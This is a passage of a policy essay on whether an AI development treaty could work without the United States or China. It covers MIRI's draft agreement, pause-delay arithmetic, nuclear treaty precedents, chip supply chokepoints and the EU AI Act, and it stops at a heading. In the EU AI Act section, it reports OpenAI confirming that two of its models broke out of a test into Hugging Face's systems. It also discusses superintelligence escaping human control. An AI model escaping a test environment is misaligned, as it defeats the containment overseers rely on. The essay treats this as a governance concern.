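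WAICO has had little effect so far. It has a secretariat in Shanghai, and China became the first country to ratify the agreement on 6 November, through a decision of its legislature (Beijing Daily, 2026). Chinese officials call all 38 signatories founding members, although the other 37 had only signed when China ratified. Guo said China would keep working to get the organisation running, which suggests that it was not yet fully operating.

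The United Nations has not treated WAICO as a rival. Its secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, has a reason to stress his approval, but he did speak at the conference, where he also argued that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. That objection would apply to an organisation dominated by China as much as to American firms.

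### Pax Silica and the draft letter

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI models. ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) lists the other founders as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The declaration is not binding, but signatories get access to shared investment opportunities, and Washington encourages them to join joint projects and adopt export controls.

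Of all these arrangements, Pax Silica comes closest to slowing the development of frontier AI, but it might slow only China's, since its members don't promise to limit what their own companies train. Like the League's embargo on Italy, it is an attempt by a group of suppliers to keep a product from a country outside the group. The League had no control over American oil, but the United States belongs to Pax Silica and can restrict the sale of advanced chips. However, China also controls critical minerals that the members need. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026), it has near-monopolies over some of these minerals and has used them to retaliate against American tariffs.

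This helps explain the American interest in Kazakhstan, which has large mineral reserves. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement a month later. Reuters called it the only country known to have joined both.

Several headlines have since reported that Washington is telling countries to choose between the two groups. These reports rest on a draft State Department letter that Reuters described on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. Officials addressed it to the 35 countries that signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June, including members of Pax Silica. The draft states that membership "cannot be held alongside" that of bodies with conflicting expectations, and that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." It does not name China or WAICO.

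The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when officials meant to send it or whether they would change it first. ChinaTechNews.com wrote on 19 August that they still had not sent it. The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents", but an American official confirmed the draft's purpose to Reuters, saying that countries "can't have it both ways". The reports are good evidence that the US government was preparing to press countries to choose, but they do not show that any country received the demand or left WAICO because of it.

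### Trade agreements without either power

Some smaller groups of countries have begun to include AI in trade agreements. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* argues that such groups can agree faster because they have fewer members with more similar views. Countries also have more reason to honour a trade agreement than a summit statement, because they can lose access to a market if they break the agreement. The article's main example for the future is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The agreement is due to include provisions on AI.

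The argument is plausible, but its best existing example only partly supports it. Singapore and Australia's digital economy agreement has binding rules on data flows, but its provisions for cooperation on AI are voluntary. Countries with similar views can also move slowly, as the slow ratification of the Council of Europe's convention shows.

Countries can also control how people use AI within their borders without an international agreement. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked the American chatbot Grok because people were using it to make deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). The blocks protected users in those countries but did not limit what Grok's developer could build.

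### The two powers by themselves

The United States and China have also negotiated without other countries. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but that he gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements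 released after the talks.

Each side could credibly threaten to stop complying if the other did, like Barrett's two countries on a lake. But that requires a promise clear enough for both to know when one of them has broken it, and "joint guardrails" without a text are not clear enough. An incident channel might still be useful because one government could ask the other about a dangerous event before reacting, but other countries would learn only what the two chose to share.

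### Limits, information and standards

No arrangement that included both the United States and China has limited AI development either. Both countries supported the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which set no limits, and the talks in Shenzhen produced no published limit. The research exemption in the Council of Europe's convention applies to every party, whether or not the United States ratifies. Governments have not yet tried to agree on a binding limit, so we cannot tell from these cases whether one would fail without the United States or China. The argument that it would fail has to rest on where the most capable systems are built.

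The record on information is better. The UN panel can work without American approval, and the Council of Europe's convention would allow its parties to share information with non-parties. But these channels do not connect with the one between Washington and Beijing, which may carry the most important reports.

Technical standards are more exposed to rivalry. WAICO plans to harmonise standards among its members. If those standards differed from the ones Pax Silica's members used, a company selling in both groups might have to test the same system twice, and governments would find it harder to compare the results. There is little sign of this so far, and the national standards bodies of the United States and China both still belong to the International Organization for Standardization, which publishes standards for AI.

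Membership also overlaps. Kazakhstan has two memberships, and Georgia has signed both the Council of Europe's convention and the WAICO agreement. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) describes WAICO as open to all sovereign states, though it also presents the Chinese and American approaches as two divergent paths. By staying out of WAICO, the United States leaves other countries free to belong to several bodies. Sending the letter would do more to split standards than staying out does, just as US sanctions have harmed the International Criminal Court more than US absence did.

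The two groups already disagree about open-weight models. WAICO's functions include supporting open-source development, and China offers its open models to developing countries to encourage them to work with it. An agreement to keep a dangerous ability out of downloadable models would require Chinese companies to withhold some of what China has been offering. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models for national security reasons, so China may be more willing to accept such an agreement than its offers suggest.

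## The argument that the precedents do not transfer

A government that wants an AI treaty without the United States or China might take encouragement from the landmine treaty, the International Criminal Court and the Paris Agreement, which have all survived the absence of at least one great power. The strongest argument against relying on these precedents has four premises:

1. The purpose of the agreement is to limit the development of dangerous frontier AI.
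2. In the period that matters, only developers under American or Chinese jurisdiction can do that development.
3. One unrestrained leader is enough to cause the harm, and restraint elsewhere does not make up for it.
4. The members cannot change the absent power's conduct in time.

If all four are true, the agreement fails no matter how many other countries join or how long it lasts. In that case, the regimes that survived are no guide, because their members could achieve something by themselves, such as clearing a minefield or convicting a militia leader.

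### MIRI's draft agreement

The fullest plan based on this reasoning comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify.

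The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. Inspectors from both countries would have to give written approval for every training run above the lower limit. MIRI's reasons for this arrangement are that most frontier development happens in the two countries and that together they have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else, by offering access to AI infrastructure and threatening sanctions.

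The draft also lets members act against countries outside the agreement. If there is credible evidence that a country is heading for superintelligence, members may sabotage its systems, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy them by military force. A coalition of middle powers could adopt the same clause, but it could not credibly threaten to bomb a data centre in the United States or China.

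MIRI accepts that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. It therefore sketches a gradual path that begins with a joint declaration and moves on to secure communication channels, advance notice of large training runs and eventually verified limits. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles an early step on this path, though neither has committed to the later steps.

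Analysts at China's Fudan University similarly inferred that a proposed conditional pause, which they link to Anthropic, would be viable only if both the United States and China took part.

### What the agreement is for

One objection to the first premise is that governments may want an AI agreement for other reasons. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) divides the work among several possible bodies, including one that sets standards and another that speeds up safety research. The table lists six purposes and, for each, shows how countries' efforts combine and the closest precedent.

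| Purpose | How efforts combine | Closest precedent | What members can do without either power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Best shot, for each warning | Accident reporting in aviation | Warn each other, but miss much of what happens inside the leading companies |
| Common standards | Coordination, since the benefit comes from using the same one | Aviation and shipping rules | Agree among themselves, at the risk of a rival standard |
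| Safety research | Best shot | Inventing a vaccine | A lot, if they can study frontier models |
| Rules on domestic use | Each country benefits mainly from its own effort | Clearing minefields | Nearly everything |
| Defence against misuse | Best shot for inventing a fix, weaker link for installing it | Disease control | A good deal |
| Limits on development | Weakest link among those able to cross the line | Nuclear weapons treaties | Very little |

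Information is easy to share because one warning can inform everybody. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests that governments report critical AI incidents within about 72 hours, as some other industries already do. It adds that international rules on aviation, nuclear safety and disease began with similarly narrow, practical steps. An agreement without the United States and China could start the same way, but many of the most serious incidents would occur at companies that the agreement does not require to report them.

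*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the international organisations for civil aviation and shipping as models for standards. The United States and China belong to both, so these organisations show what common standards can achieve, but not whether such standards would survive without a great power.

Safety research is more like deflecting an asteroid, one of Barrett's examples in Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), because one successful effort protects every country. If members invented a reliable way to check what a data centre is computing, the United States and China could adopt it years later. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists such verification methods among the safer subjects for rivals to work on together. The main obstacle is again access to the most capable models.

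Defence against misuse combines two rules. A single laboratory can write a fix for a security flaw, but a network that never installs it stays open to attack and may infect others. Arce and Sandler list the control of computer viruses among their in-between cases.

Most of these purposes do not require the United States or China to join. Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that none of the first five stops anyone from building a dangerous system, which is why they want a treaty. But the argument then applies only to limits on frontier development, and a treaty that failed to limit it could still be worth having for its rules on hospitals and police.

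### Who can build a dangerous system

Whether only American and Chinese developers can cross a compute threshold depends on where it is set. No middle-power company is known to have reached California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but MIRI's ceiling is a hundred times lower. About 300 H100 chips could reach it in a little over three months. At the 2025 prices in MIRI's draft, those chips would cost roughly $9 million, which dozens of countries could afford.

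Even a fixed level of AI ability takes less computation to reach as methods improve. MIRI cites research which found that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A single invention can also speed this up. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the number of operations by a factor of about seven, which would otherwise have taken almost two years.

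Diffusion is therefore a good objection to the second premise, but it does little to show that a treaty without the two powers would work. If Japan and Brazil could both build a dangerous system, their membership would be a real restraint, but the United States and China could still build one too, and probably sooner. The argument requires only that one country outside the agreement be able to build such a system.

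An agreement between the United States and China alone would stop being sufficient once a third country caught up. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that researchers might move to countries outside the agreement, and that members might secretly place laboratories there. Middle powers could help by joining before their own companies were able to exceed the agreement's limits, when they would have little to give up.

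### Defence and preparation

The harm an AI system causes depends partly on how well other countries have prepared. If a company outside the agreement releases a model that can break into hospital computers, hospitals that have already fixed their software will suffer less. Governments can also check orders for synthetic DNA, keep power stations off the public internet and practise their response to an attack. None of this requires the model's maker to cooperate, so for this kind of misuse, effort in other countries does make up for some of the leader's lack of restraint.

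MIRI replies that defence will sometimes fail. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may get the new tools first. A superintelligent system might also invent forms of attack that nobody has prepared for.

How much attackers would gain is debatable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss the fear that AI could find an enemy's nuclear submarines and so remove its ability to retaliate. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

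Defenders may also need the absent power's help. Some safety measures may require advanced AI, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A country that relies on an American model to find flaws in its software can suddenly lose access to it, as foreign users of Mythos did in June 2026.

The third premise is strongest for the danger that most worries MIRI, a system that escapes human control. Better software security in Spain would probably not contain a superintelligence built in California. Experts disagree about how likely such an escape is. In a 2023 survey that MIRI cites, 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans, and the rest gave a lower one. Even a risk of a few per cent would justify great effort to prevent it. But the premise is much weaker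 for the more ordinary harms that governments also want to reduce.

### How much time a pause buys

Suppose that the danger begins just above the level of today's best system, and that all developers improve at the same steady pace. If the leader stops, the first system above that level will come from the closest developer that carries on. If that developer is n months behind, the pause has bought n months. When several developers remain outside the agreement, the delay D is the smallest of their lags:

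D = min(n₁, n₂, …), counting only developers outside the agreement.

MIRI estimates that China is about six months behind the United States, and that the next closest country is probably a couple of years behind. Those figures give the following delays:

| Who stops | Who crosses the line first | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Every country except the United States and China | United States | None |
| China and all the others | United States | None |
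| United States and all the others except China | China | About 6 months |
| United States and China only | A third country | About 2 years |
| Every country | Nobody, while the agreement holds | As long as it lasts |

A hundred middle powers joining an agreement would not change the delay unless both the United States and China had also joined. If both had, the middle powers' participation would turn a two-year delay into a lasting halt.

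The result is the same if the leader slows down instead of stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Suppose that the leader goes at half speed and the outsider is six months behind. After a year, the outsider has caught up, but the leader has made only the progress it would otherwise have made in six months, so the slowdown has gained six months. Any other reduced speed gives the same total. Slowing down spreads the gain over a longer period, which leaves more time to study each new system, but it does not increase the gain.

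The example assumes that the outsider's pace does not change when the leader stops. It might fall, because Chinese developers learn partly from the outputs of American models and would have nothing newer to copy. At half the pace, the six-month delay would become twelve months. The pace might also rise if researchers left the companies that had stopped and moved to the outsider. If that made the outsider 50% faster, the delay would shrink to four months.

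The example also assumes that the outsider wants to continue. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so. If they are right, an American pause might last much longer than six months before anyone crossed the line. But an American government would be relying on Chinese intentions that it could not verify and that might change.

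The assumption of equal speed is also a simplification. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, which matters more than a few months' lead in research. With more chips, a country can run more experiments and, as AI improves, more AI researchers. A Chinese company that caught up during a pause might therefore fall behind again once the Americans resumed. This is a good reason to think the United States could pause without permanently losing its lead. It has less bearing on when someone first crosses the line, since China would only need to get slightly further than where the Americans had stopped.

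Six months could be very valuable for repairing software before a new hacking tool spreads, but it would be far too short for MIRI's goal of learning how to build superintelligence safely. MIRI thinks even five years might not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also believes that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that the United States would probably need an international agreement.

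The case in which only the United States joins may also be unrealistic. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". An American government that shared this view would not sign a limit that China had refused. China's absence could then keep the United States out too, which would cut the delay from six months to nothing. To avoid this, Lifland suggests that the United States pause at once to show China it is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations fail.

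### Whether an outsider could change in time

The landmine treaty is the main reason to hope that members can influence a power that refuses to join. But on Bower's account, the United States took until 2014, 17 years after the treaty opened for signature, to effectively give up landmines, and it reversed that policy six years later. Influence that slow could come too late for AI, where the gap between American and Chinese models is a matter of months.

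Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* puts the doubling time of AI's abilities at seven months for software development and five months for cybersecurity. At the cybersecurity rate, AI systems would become eight times as capable in the 15 months the landmine treaty took to enter into force. In June 2026, Amodei also contrasted AI's "lightning pace" with the slowness of legislation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

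The best objection to the fourth premise is that a government can change its mind for its own reasons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the beliefs that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence are also reasons to cooperate. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might sabotage or attack it. A project large enough to build superintelligence would be very hard to hide. A government that holds these beliefs should therefore prefer an agreement to a race.

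This argument may persuade a careful government, but it has not yet produced an agreement. Nearly two years after it appeared, neither the United States nor China has accepted any published limit on development. Leaders might also believe that a race is dangerous and still expect to win it.

A great power might also make AI safer without joining any agreement. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for countries that gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. For example, the United States could enforce safety standards on its own companies, mainly for its own benefit, and other countries would be safer too. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that separate decisions by rival powers can also intensify a race.

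In both cases the absent power changes its conduct without pressure from the treaty's members, so neither case shows that members can cause such a change. Members could still make such a change easier to carry out. MIRI stresses that measures must be ready to negotiate when leaders decide to act, and IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on ways to verify an agreement. A tested inspection method would be useful to the United States and China even if the countries that developed it had no influence over the decision to negotiate.

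The fourth premise is therefore convincing as a claim about norms and persuasion. But members may be able to apply pressure faster in other ways, since some control supplies that American and Chinese AI companies need.

### The nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the closest precedent for a limit on frontier AI that both the United States and China refuse. Governments adopted it in 2017 to ban the development, possession, use and threatened use of nuclear weapons. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* explains that it needed fifty ratifications to enter into force, reached that number in October 2020, and took effect in January 2021. As with the landmine treaty, no particular country could block it.

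According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026), 101 countries had signed or joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by November 2026. None of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them, and all nine are investing heavily in their arsenals. Another 33 countries rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, and many of them are taking a more direct part in nuclear activities.

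Few countries have had to give anything up to join the ban on nuclear weapons. Nearly all the members had already promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, not to acquire them. The ban adds some duties, such as not relying on an ally's nuclear weapons, but most of the countries for which that would be a sacrifice have stayed out.

Members have made more progress on work they can do themselves. At the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, they agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they did not settle how to pay for this help over the longer term. Funding is also the main weakness of the landmine treaty.

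The treaty's supporters expect it to influence the nuclear powers eventually. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) argues that outlawed weapons come to seem illegitimate and then lose political support and funding. There is little sign of this yet. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports that more than 12,000 warheads remain, that the total is likely to grow, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

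Nine years is a short time to judge such a norm. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor points out that the ban has recently gained members at about the same pace as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did at the same age. It attributes the growth of arsenals mainly to relations between the major powers, including Russia's war against Ukraine, which the ban could not have prevented. The evidence therefore leaves open whether stigma can work on nuclear powers, but it shows that a treaty can win the support of half the world's countries and still leave the activity it prohibits unrestrained for most of a decade. An AI agreement may have less time than that to take effect.

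An AI limit might be easier to accept than a nuclear ban in one respect, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence, whereas nuclear powers would have to give up weapons they have relied on for defence for decades. MIRI cites an international protocol against blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a dangerous technology early. But the United States, Russia and China all joined that protocol, so it offers little evidence of what a ban can do without them.

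### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded for a long time without two nuclear powers. It entered into force in 1970 and aimed mainly to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. France and China, which had both tested bombs by 1964, did not join until 1992. At first sight this is strong evidence against the argument, since the treaty covered a very dangerous technology and still had an effect without these great powers.

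However, the two countries with by far the largest nuclear arsenals were members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty from the start. The treaty could not enter into force until the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and forty other countries had ratified it. The superpowers could also put pressure on their allies. In the 1970s, for example, the United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes.

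The treaty also needed less from France and China than an AI limit would need from an absent developer. Both countries already had nuclear weapons, and keeping them did not add to the number of nuclear powers. The danger was that they would help other countries get them. France said in 1968 that it would behave as if it had joined, but it later agreed to sell Pakistan a plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs. It withdrew from the deal in 1978 under American pressure. Many accounts also say that China gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s. An outsider can do a lot of damage by sharing what it already has, and a company that publishes a dangerous model's weights shares the model with everyone at once.

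According to MIRI's draft, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 parties and is generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear powers down. But India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea left and then tested one. If each additional nuclear power adds to the danger, having only four new ones in half a century can count as a success. But if a single superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, an AI treaty would fail if even one country built one.

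France and China joined the treaty in 1992, which shows that a great power can join late. But both joined soon after the end of the Cold War, so the treaty's influence probably explains only part of their decisions. The two strongest nuclear powers had also supported the treaty for more than twenty years by then. An AI limit that followed the same pattern would start with the United States and China, and countries whose developers were a couple of years behind could join later.

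## What states outside the United States and China can withhold or offer

American and Chinese AI developers depend on foreign suppliers and customers. Making the most advanced chips requires Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory, and the European Union is one of the largest markets for the finished models. If members of an AI agreement could change American and Chinese conduct by threatening to cut off any of these supplies or access to the EU market, the agreement could reach its goal without either country joining.

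### From Dutch machines to Korean memory

A chip factory coats a disc of silicon with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto it, and other chemicals etch the pattern into the surface. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths of light, and the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the EUV lithography machines, about 70 a year according to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. The finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that keep it supplied with data.

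| Supply | Main source and share | When a cut-off would bite | Possible replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | Over years, since installed machines keep working | None soon |
| Photoresist | Japanese companies, about 90% | Within months, as stocks run out | A few small producers elsewhere |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan), about 90% | Within weeks or months | TSMC's plant in Arizona, Samsung and Intel, on a smaller scale |
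| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), about 80% | Within months | Micron, an American company |

Apart from ASML's monopoly, the shares are rounded industry estimates from around 2025. The timings are even rougher, because nobody has tried a complete cut-off.

A factory that lacks any one of these supplies cannot make advanced AI chips, so a single supplier country could severely disrupt production by withholding its exports. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI supply chain with that for nuclear equipment. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each item that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59.

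ASML has the most complete monopoly of these suppliers, but if it stopped selling EUV machines, the effect would take the longest to appear because TSMC could keep using the ones it has. Withdrawing the ASML engineers who work alongside those machines would have an effect sooner, but it would hurt Taiwan before any AI developer. Withholding Japan's materials would also have a faster effect, because chipmakers' stocks would run out. In 2019 Japan tightened its export controls on photoresist and two other chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers kept producing by using their stocks and finding other suppliers, though Japan also continued to grant licences, so this was a much milder test than an embargo.

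Even a complete embargo would leave developers with the chips they already have. But if new capacity kept doubling every nine months, as it has recently, a country that could buy no new chips would have about half the compute it had expected after nine months, and a quarter after eighteen. Belfield argues that stockpiling would not get around this, because older chips soon become uncompetitive. That argument applies to a single holdout whose rivals still get new chips, but if members cut off both the United States and China, neither would fall behind the other.

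### What American control leaves to the suppliers

The Netherlands should have more bargaining power than almost any other middle power. Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about negotiations between 2022 and 2024 over ASML's sales to China. The talks concerned ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines because export controls already covered its extreme ultraviolet machines.

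The Dutch seemed at first to have some influence. The United States restricted its own equipment makers in October 2022, partly to show that it would share the cost. The Dutch agreed to controls in January 2023 but did not impose them until June, and ASML could continue some deliveries into January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

But the two governments had planned the delay together, and the Dutch revoked some export licences after Washington objected to the volume of sales. In October 2023 the United States also claimed authority over less advanced Dutch machines that the Dutch rules did not cover, and the Netherlands adopted matching controls in September 2024. No former American official told Dylan that fear of Dutch retaliation had restrained the United States. They had held back mainly to preserve the alliance, and several regretted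 not pressing harder.

The United States has considerable control over ASML. The light source for ASML's EUV machines comes from its subsidiary in San Diego, and ASML makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. A US export regulation, the foreign direct product rule, also lets Washington restrict goods made abroad with American technology. The Dutch government could cause serious harm by stopping exports, but doing so might destroy ASML's business.

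Former officials may exaggerate how much control they had. The talks were also about sales to China, so the Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from American customers. Still, the case is good evidence that a monopoly does not guarantee influence. Dylan concludes that a middle power needs a product the leading power cannot easily replace, must lose less from a cut-off than the leading power does, and must withstand retaliation for long enough. The first is the only condition the Netherlands clearly meets. Taiwan is in an even harder position because it relies on the United States for defence against China.

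The same suppliers have much more power over China when the United States is on their side. China has had no legal access to EUV machines since 2019, which helps explain why Huawei produces so much less AI compute than Nvidia. MIRI argues that a coalition with control of advanced chips, factories and cloud access could enforce a halt even if some countries did not join. This is plausible if the coalition includes the United States but not China. Without the United States, members would be trying to withhold chips designed by American companies and made in factories that depend on American software.

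### Selling in Europe

Market access gives the European Union a different kind of influence. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, to document their models and adopt a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

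These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Yicai reports that the Commission can now demand documents, test models, order changes and have a model taken off the European market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that would be €1.5 billion, though losing the European market could cost it far more.

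A voluntary code of practice sets out one way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. They must still obey the Act (Kroet, 2025). Meta refused to sign, saying that the code restricts innovation.

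No major Chinese developer appears on the list either. This is a serious gap, because banning a Chinese company's services in Europe would not stop people from using open-weight models they had already downloaded.

Enforcement has started slowly. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A month earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post.

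By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. Campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use the Act's full powers if necessary. They also warned that its most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Checking those declarations takes expert staff, and the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

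The United States has opposed European technology rules, though its best-documented threats in 2026 concern laws other than the AI Act. Penfrat (2026) quotes a POLITICO report from October that Washington would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless Brussels enforced the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of large online platforms, less strictly. In July, American lawmakers asked for a trade investigation into that law and the Digital Services Act, which covers online content (Stanciuc, 2026). On AI, the US government accused the Commission in 2025 of forcing American companies to sign the code. It could easily use the steel tariffs to press for changes to the AI Act too.

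*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes a disagreement among researchers about whether European rules change models elsewhere. Some argue that companies can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. Others argue that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second argument is more convincing for safeguards built in during training, and the first is more convincing for reports and disclosures.

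The Act has more force than anything comparable among middle powers. The same mapping found that no other jurisdiction it covered legally requires developers to evaluate their models. But a threat to ban a model from sale has little effect on a California company that builds a dangerous model for its own use. The company may also accept losing its European customers if it expects superintelligence to be worth much more.

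### Montreal's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the ozone treaty, used trade to change the choices of countries outside it. Members had to stop importing CFCs, the main ozone-damaging chemicals, from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them. A non-party could avoid these bans by showing that it was following the treaty's limits.

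Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, explain that a ban on trade between members and non-members creates a tipping point. When few countries have joined, joining cuts a country off from most of its trading partners, but once enough have joined, staying out does. The Montreal Protocol therefore entered into force only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances.

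A simplified version of Barrett and Dannenberg's model shows how high the tipping point can be. Suppose there are N identical countries, and members and non-members impose tariffs on each other. Free trade with one partner is worth g to a country, and avoiding the treaty's obligations saves it f. If k other countries have joined, joining them brings gains of gk from trade with members, but loses g(N − 1 − k) from trade with outsiders and also costs f. A country gains from joining only if

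k > (N − 1)/2 + f/(2g).

More than half of the other countries must therefore join first. With 21 countries and f equal to 4g, a country would need 13 of the other 20 to join before it did. The economist William Nordhaus's earlier model of a "climate club" assumed that outsiders had agreed not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg consider such a promise unconvincing, since countries usually refrain from tariffs only because they fear retaliation.

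They also ran an experiment in which groups voted on whether to link trade to a public good. In one version a single player could impose the link on everyone, and in the other it took effect only if a majority large enough to pass the tipping point voted for it. Groups tried the link more often in the first version, but in the second they succeeded more often and were better off overall. An AI agreement should therefore probably not begin trade penalties until it has enough members.

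The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI agreement without the United States would lack. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a few other companies in rich countries made most of the rest. The United States ratified the treaty before it took effect, so countries that stayed out lost access to DuPont's CFCs. If the United States had stayed out too, those countries could have kept buying from DuPont.

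Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement resembles Montreal in this respect. Members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries whose AI rules met international safety standards. They would start with a chip registry, initially based on reports from as few as six companies, and then add audits and security features built into the chips. They would use chip supplies to enforce the safety standards only at the last stage. A country that later met the standards could buy chips again, so the agreement would offer China a way out of the present export controls.

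Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-made alternatives, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia might resent having others decide whether they can buy chips. The larger limitation here is that the agreement builds on American export controls and needs five producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It could put pressure on China if China did not join, but Belfield did not design it to do the same to the United States.

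### A treaty without either superpower

One proposal would have middle powers try to prevent superintelligence before either superpower agrees to help. It would work in stages:

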